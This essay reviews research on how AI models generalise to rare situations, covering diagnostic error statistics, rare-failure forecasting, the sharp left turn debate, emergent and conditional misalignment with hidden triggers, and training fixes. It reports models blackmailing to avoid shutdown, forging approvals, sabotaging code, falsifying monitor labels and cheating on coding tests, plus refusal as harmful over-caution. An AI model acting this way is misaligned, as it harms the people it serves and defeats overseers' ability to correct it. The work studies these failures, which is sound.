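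These comparisons don't test the typical error well, because every patient had an uncommon disease. The language models compared with DeepRare also received a prompt written for rare-disease diagnosis, which removes much of the bias toward the common answer. A model used in a general clinic would not be told in advance that a case is unusual.

For the same reason, the tests don't measure false alarms, which can far outnumber real cases, as they do in laboratory tests of unlikely hypotheses. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000 and a system wrongly suggests it for 1% of the other patients, there are about 100 false alarms for each real case. A system tuned to do well on rare-disease tests could cause many unnecessary biopsies and scans.

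Doctors and a diagnostic system can catch some of each other's mistakes. When junior specialists disagreed with PULSE and were wrong, seeing its output led them to the right diagnosis 35–47% of the time. But they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Widespread use of one model would also make second opinions less useful. Two doctors may overlook a disease for different reasons, but two hospitals that use the same model are likely to get the same wrong answer.

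### Why average scores hide the problem

Among 10,000 patients with the same symptom, ten might have a rare and dangerous disease. A system that always names the common cause would be 99.9% accurate and miss all ten. A second system might find eight of the ten but wrongly suspect the disease in 50 other patients. It would be only about 99.5% accurate, so a ranking by average accuracy would put the more dangerous system first. Scoring rare and common cases separately would reveal the difference, as would penalizing a missed case of the disease more than an unnecessary test.

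A single average also hides inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variants, each group based on a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries.

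The top five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86%. They could solve every group of variants some of the time, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably.

Much of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four tries in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The result matters because people who automate a task need it to work every time. It is weaker evidence about frequency effects, since the researchers didn't measure how rare the questions were, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

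### What a clean test record rules out

Even a perfect score leaves room for many failures. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or up to 10,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure. The model that solved all 25 of the harder engineering problems could still fail on up to about 11% of similar ones, by the exact calculation.

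The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose the model always fails in a situation that arises once in 100,000 uses. A random sample of 3,000 tests has only a 3% chance of including that situation, but it would come up about 100 times a day in real use. Testers who know about the situation can test it separately and expose the problem with far fewer tests.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

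Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from tests that the model passes. A prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if someone repeats it a million times. The researchers therefore estimate each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted output, then extrapolate from how this probability rises among the riskiest prompts.

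Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C·n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In this invented example, the first two columns are measurements and the last two are forecasts:

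| | 1 prompt in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure is at least | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures, but if the pattern holds, a wider release will include prompts that fail more than 1% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024 by asking them how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. This tested refusals rather than competence, but the method should work for any error that testers can recognise. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time.

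An error of a factor of ten is large for a hospital, since a forecast of 100 failures could mean anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Such a forecast is still much more informative than a test record with no failures. But the largest extrapolation was a thousandfold, and public use of a popular model can be many thousands of times larger than a test.

Measuring very small probabilities by repeating each prompt is expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a cheaper way, called importance sampling. The researchers steer a copy of the model so that it produces harmful outputs often, then correct for the steering:

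estimated probability = average of [1 if the output is harmful, otherwise 0] × P(output | original model) / P(output | steered model)

If the steered copy produces a certain harmful output 10% of the time and the original would produce it once in a million tries, each occurrence counts as 0.00001. The average over all the copy's samples is then one in a million, and estimating it takes perhaps a few hundred samples instead of several million.

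Both methods estimate how a model will behave on prompts like those in the sample. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. Their curve describes the riskiest members of a known population, so it can't include kinds of situations missing from that population. Such situations arise constantly in medicine, where researchers describe some 260 to 280 new rare diseases every year. A test set from last year has no labelled cases of this year's diseases, however many patients it covers. A system with retrieval can look up a new disease once somebody has described it, but not when the first patients appear.

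Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecasts continuously on real use, which would add new situations to the sample as they appear. This could give early warning of a problem that grows slowly, but it wouldn't help when the first failure is a disaster.

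## Whether safe behaviour carries over to unprecedented circumstances

A model may miss a rare disease because it lacks a skill or fails to use it, but if it finds the disease and then falsifies the patient's record to meet a target, that is a failure of conduct. Developers train models to be honest, to stay within the authority people give them and to decline to do harm. If this conduct depends on frequency in training, as skills do, a model will behave less well in situations that its training rarely covered.

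That seems to have happened in at least one important case. In 2025, Anthropic published fictional tests in which an AI agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and models from several companies sometimes did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They think a model in a situation this training didn't cover falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do, and a lot of the text about AI is science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

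The blackmail tests also put much more pressure on a model than most chats do, so this result doesn't isolate a frequency effect. But when the researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the chats used in safety training, behaviour in the agent tests improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the task. Safeguards have also tended to be weaker in languages less common in training text.

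### Four combinations

Competence and good conduct can fail separately. Suppose an AI agent orders drugs for a hospital and faces a shortage unlike any in its training:

| | Safe conduct carries over | Safe conduct doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Competence carries over | It finds a new supplier and asks before exceeding its budget | It gets the drugs by forging an approval, and hides this |
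| Competence doesn't carry over | It reports that it can't solve the problem, or makes an honest mistake | It forges an approval so clumsily that the supplier notices |

An agent that stays competent but stops behaving well is the most dangerous, because it is likely to succeed at something harmful and to conceal it. An agent that loses both its competence and its good conduct can still do great damage, since deleting a database takes little skill, but people have a better chance of noticing in time. An honest agent that makes a mistake can also kill someone, though it won't work against the people trying to put things right.

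A limit on novelty would therefore not make a system safe. Most harmful acts are old, and novels and court reports contain many accounts of forgery, blackmail and fraud. A model that could never have an original idea would still know how to commit them, and could do so in unprecedented circumstances. A limit on novelty might also affect conduct more than skill. For example, a model that can't work out what honesty requires in a strange situation may still be able to write a persuasive email.

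### The argument that skill outlasts good conduct

Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that, by default, some future very capable AI system will become good at fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, and that its alignment will fail at the same time, meaning it won't pursue what the people responsible for it intend. This is the most dangerous combination, and Soares calls the moment it arises the "sharp left turn".

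The argument starts from a difference between skills and goals. Many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic and the same physical world lie behind all of them. A system that learns some of these lessons therefore tends to learn the rest. Nothing comparable leads it to adopt the goals its developers intended, since an accurate thinker can pursue almost any goal. A capable system with slightly wrong goals also has a reason to get round the restraints that developers trained into it, because being shut down, for example, would stop it from achieving those goals.

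Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that gave our ancestors more surviving descendants, including hunger and sexual desire. These drives served that end well until people became clever enough to invent contraception. Human abilities carried over to new tasks such as building rockets, but the "goal" of natural selection did not carry over at all.

Researchers had already seen the same pattern in small AI systems and called it goal misgeneralisation. In the best-known case, from 2021, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end. This shows that an agent can keep its skill in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. However, this agent had no knowledge of what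 its designers wanted, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want.

Soares anticipated that reply. He doesn't count correct answers to moral questions as evidence of alignment, since understanding a value is different from acting on it. He admits this makes his view hard to test in advance, because he expects most of the reassuring evidence to appear whether he is right or wrong. He also accepts that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust their training.

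*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a related argument about how neural networks learn. It argues that training favours simple solutions, and that this helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps behaviour that fits human values. The latter may fail to carry over even if the model fully understands what its supervisors want.

### Checking success and checking acceptability

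The search view gives a more concrete reason to expect competence to carry over to new circumstances better than safe behaviour does, because the test that selects among candidate plans usually measures only whether a plan works. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute over Soares's argument, points out that proof assistants can check formal mathematics perfectly, but nothing does the same for moral philosophy, law or running a business.

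Let v be the share of candidate plans that break a rule, and let s₁ and s₂ be the success rates of the plans that break a rule and of those that don't. The share of successful plans that break a rule is

v·s₁ / (v·s₁ + (1 − v)·s₂)

These invented figures assume that 5% of candidates break a rule, and that breaking it makes success more likely:

| | Familiar problem | Rare problem |
|---|---|---|
| Honest plans that succeed | 10% | 0.1% |
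| Rule-breaking plans that succeed | 20% | 2% |
| Successful plans that break a rule | 10% | 51% |
| The same, after a reviewer removes nine in ten of them | 1% | 10% |

Honest plans fail more often on rare problems, so selecting the plans that succeed leaves a larger proportion of dishonest ones. A frequency effect on skill can therefore lead to more dishonest conduct, even if the model's tendency to cheat stays the same.

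Developers sometimes test whether a model will cheat by giving it a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly, such as one with an unachievable time limit. If the model's program passes the task's tests, the model must have cheated. An unsolved problem may look much the same, since nobody knows in advance whether an honest solution exists.

People can write some limits as automatic checks, such as a maximum payment or a list of files that an agent may not open. These checks work in any circumstances that people anticipated when writing them. In a truly new situation, the relevant limit may not exist, and thoughtful people may disagree about what it should be.

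### The argument that good conduct carries over further

Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion from Soares in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging whether an outcome is good is generally easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know when things haven't gone their way long before they can do much about it. In AI training, the part that scores a model's answers for human approval is often a small addition to a large model, which suggests that judging takes little extra learning.

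Millidge also argues that a language model learns human values as a by-product of learning to predict text, because people write about their values constantly. Values appear often in pretraining data, even if a particular dilemma never does. Also, a system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad. This caution works badly for skills, because an agent that avoids everything uncertain never learns to do anything new.

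The argument is weakest where it assumes that a model will act on what it knows. Claude 4 models could surely have said that blackmail is wrong, yet in one example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model described its plan as something that "could be considered blackmail" before going ahead. Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in an agent. He also warns that an agent that optimises hard against a score may find flaws in whatever produces it, which is the same weakness that makes search risky. Treating uncertain outcomes as bad protects people only if the system notices that it is uncertain and if doing nothing is safe. A hospital agent that stopped ordering drugs during a shortage out of caution could harm patients.

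The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, optimists claim that if an AI has a robust motive to be helpful or harmless, that motive can guide it in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists doubt that the AI has this motive, since a different one could produce the same behaviour in training. Experiments can help here because researchers can change what a model learns, then test it in a different setting to see what the training taught it.

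### Bad code and bad advice

In the most surprising of these experiments, training a model on one narrow task changed how it answered unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none before the training. It recommended illegal schemes, praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave people. GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers about half the time. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

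Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. The model seems to learn something like "I am an assistant that harms people", not just "I write flawed code".

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some evidence for this reading. A "subspace" is a small set of directions in a model's internal activity. When the researchers blocked one subspace throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the first subspace to a model that had received no harmful training also produced misaligned answers. Pretraining had apparently already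 given the model a bad character, which the narrow fine-tuning task then brought out.

If so, a model doesn't have to learn each behaviour separately. A single good trait could cover situations that nobody trained for, but one small defect in the training data can affect behaviour just as widely.

### Misconduct that standard tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing good examples with the bad ones, an obvious remedy, mostly teaches the model when to misbehave. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual questions both plainly and with an instruction to put the answer in a template that resembled code.

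| Insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The figures are percentages of misaligned answers. A tester who used only plain questions would have passed all of these models. Some misaligned answers appeared with the template even when 5% of the training mix was insecure code.

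A second experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which contained fish and a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time for someone bored on a fishing trip. Two other remedies also left hidden problems: further training on up to 10,000 good conversations, and a training prompt that presented the bad behaviour as acceptable so that the model wouldn't learn it as part of its character. Dubiński and colleagues even found misconduct in GPT-4.1 after training it on code that users had requested for teaching, a version of the data that Betley and colleagues had thought was safe. The misconduct appeared only when the test question mentioned an educational purpose.

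This is more worrying than the original discovery for unprecedented circumstances, because a new situation may share a detail with a bad example in the training data, and nobody would think to test for that detail. Testing a larger random sample of ordinary questions wouldn't help much.

It would be wrong to conclude that every model is this fragile. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They tested eight kinds of misconduct and excluded questions from the same field as the training data. For each kind, they measured

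Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is zero if nothing changed and one if the model misbehaved every time. The average ran from 0.565 for Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8, with 27 billion. There was no clear relationship with size. Betley and colleagues had reported that the effect was stronger in more capable models, but the two newest models in this comparison were the most resistant.

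The results at both extremes call for some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8 barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Gemma 4, the other resistant model, averaged just 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception, the behaviour that rose most consistently across models. A score of 0.425 would raise a starting rate of 60% to 77%.

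### What models read about AI

If models fall back on the descriptions of AI in their training data, adding descriptions of well-behaved AI might improve their behaviour. Tice and colleagues tested this by training models on synthetic documents about AI. They found that stories of misbehaving AI made models behave worse, while stories of well-behaved AI seemed to help. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action, another on the same number about AIs that chose the wrong one, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training, with no safety training.

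On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences mostly vanished on questions further from the documents. In realistic chats, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved better. In agent tasks, the three copies had similar average scores.

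Kutasov and colleagues had more success. They trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate test, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's documents gave reasons, but OpenAI's also explained why each AI had rejected the alternative, so giving reasons probably doesn't by itself explain Anthropic's better result. A more obvious difference is the later training, which aimed at harmlessness in Anthropic's case and at mathematics, coding and question answering in OpenAI's. Reading such documents may help only if later training builds on it. The two teams also used different models, documents and tests, so nobody can yet say which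 difference mattered.

### Examples, reasons and rules

It is easier to test whether principles carry over better than examples. Kutasov and colleagues did so with Claude Sonnet 4, measuring how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios designed to elicit each behaviour.

| Extra training | Tokens of training text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
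| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing them with ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on around 10,000 examples of the right action in situations close to the target one barely helped, which is odd if a model's behaviour depends simply on how often it has seen a situation. Adding reasons to the examples helped far more. The advice conversations helped most relative to the amount of data, even though a person faced the dilemma in them and the model only had to discuss it.

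The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, so the result doesn't show that just any discussion of ethics is enough.

Training close to the test can also create false confidence in a model's safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and almost stopped blackmailing. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those scenarios.

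Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed more directly how reasons affect what a model learns from examples. They first trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical examples of those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and economics. The examples alone couldn't determine how the model would generalise, and the same is true of any finite set of examples of good conduct.

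The researchers then wrote a set of principles about accepting replacement and shutdown, and trained models on documents explaining those principles before training them on ordinary conversations. In unfamiliar agent scenarios, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. A standard method that trains a model to reason about its rules, but without the documents, lowered misconduct to 48% and 14%. With enough training examples, that method matched the documents' results on the second model, so the documents may mostly reduce the amount of training data needed.

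The study also compared three versions of the same five rules. Models behaved better when the rules came with either reasons or more detailed subrules. They less often twisted a rule to justify harm, for instance by treating their own deletion as the sort of irreversible action that a rule forbids. One model did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* notes that the study covered one kind of misconduct and didn't test whether the gains survive reinforcement learning.

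### Judgement and fixed limits

Anthropic relies on this idea. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation" and can do harm when followed rigidly. It also says that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong general lesson. A model that always recommends professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. Emergent misalignment makes this plausible, since a narrow habit did change a model's conduct broadly.

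But the same document gives reasons to prefer rules when errors are severe, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people could manipulate the model. In an unprecedented, high-stakes situation, rules are likely to be missing and misjudgement would do the most harm, so the general preference for judgement doesn't determine which approach is better. Askell and colleagues' solution is a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never giving serious help to someone making a weapon capable of mass casualties. A model can always comply with all of them by refusing to act. But Askell and colleagues intend these limits as a backstop for flagrant cases, and most new situations won't be flagrant.

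The experiments are stronger evidence for giving reasons along with rules than for replacing rules with judgement. Li and colleagues' more detailed rules also helped, and every model in that comparison had rules to reason about.

### What developers report about their own models

Almost all of these tests use short fictional scenarios, which differ from long tasks in a real company. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2026 paper that developers can't train a model's conduct for every situation it will meet, and that a model that looks aligned in internal tests may not be robustly aligned in real use. The company found that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic settings made good conduct more robust. This fits Anthropic's finding that varied safety training helps in situations the training didn't cover.

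Developers still find serious misconduct in their models. In 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to train AI monitors and coached whistleblowers. Case studies can't show how common such behaviour is, but these show that the problem did not end with Claude 4. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail and sabotage tests, yet Kutasov and colleagues wrote that their methods could not rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action on its own initiative. Stronger models that work for longer without supervision have since replaced it.

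This evidence favours neither Soares nor Millidge outright. Good conduct can carry over to scenarios quite unlike the training data, which is more than Soares's argument suggests shallow alignment would achieve. But he predicted that failure would come in systems far more capable than these, and that weaker ones would give reassuring results. The experiments also show that conduct depends on cues and coverage in ways that ordinary tests miss, so even if models learn our values easily, as Millidge claims, that isn't enough reason to trust them to act on those values.

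### What each view implies for deployment

On any of the three views, it would be a mistake to ask for human approval only when a situation seems unusual. A question about a fishing trip doesn't look unusual, and neither does a rare disease with common symptoms. It is easier to classify actions by their possible effects. A person's approval can be required for moving a large sum of money, deleting records, changing a patient's treatment or giving another system more access, however routine the request appears. Someone also has to be available to give it, because an agent can also do harm by waiting.

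If the ceiling view is right, the main danger outside familiar work is incompetence, and a narrow scope is the best protection. A hospital might let a system draft letters and check prescriptions for common conditions, but have it pass a case to a doctor whenever the evidence fits none of those conditions well. People who hold this view should still guard against misconduct, even if they don't expect the system to invent anything, because a narrow system with access to payroll can commit an ordinary fraud.

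Under the scaling view, the scope can widen as models improve, provided that developers measure conduct separately from skill. Testers should measure conduct on long, unfamiliar tasks kept out of training, and repeat the measurements after any fine-tuning, since 6,000 examples of bad code were enough to change GPT-4o's conduct. If skill rises from one generation of models to the next but conduct on these tasks doesn't improve as much, people should keep the final decision over irreversible actions, even where the model already predicts better than they do.

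On the search view, ideas and actions should be treated differently. A system can search freely for proofs, designs or drug candidates as long as it works in isolation and nothing happens until a person uses the result. If the system will carry out the resulting plan itself, a good score shows only that the plan is likely to work. Someone also has to examine the means, and if no reviewer can understand them, the system should abstain. Mathematicians could accept 17 million lines of proof that none of them had read, because Lean checked everything they needed to know about it. But a plan of that length for running a power grid would not be safe to accept just because it had kept the lights on in a simulation.
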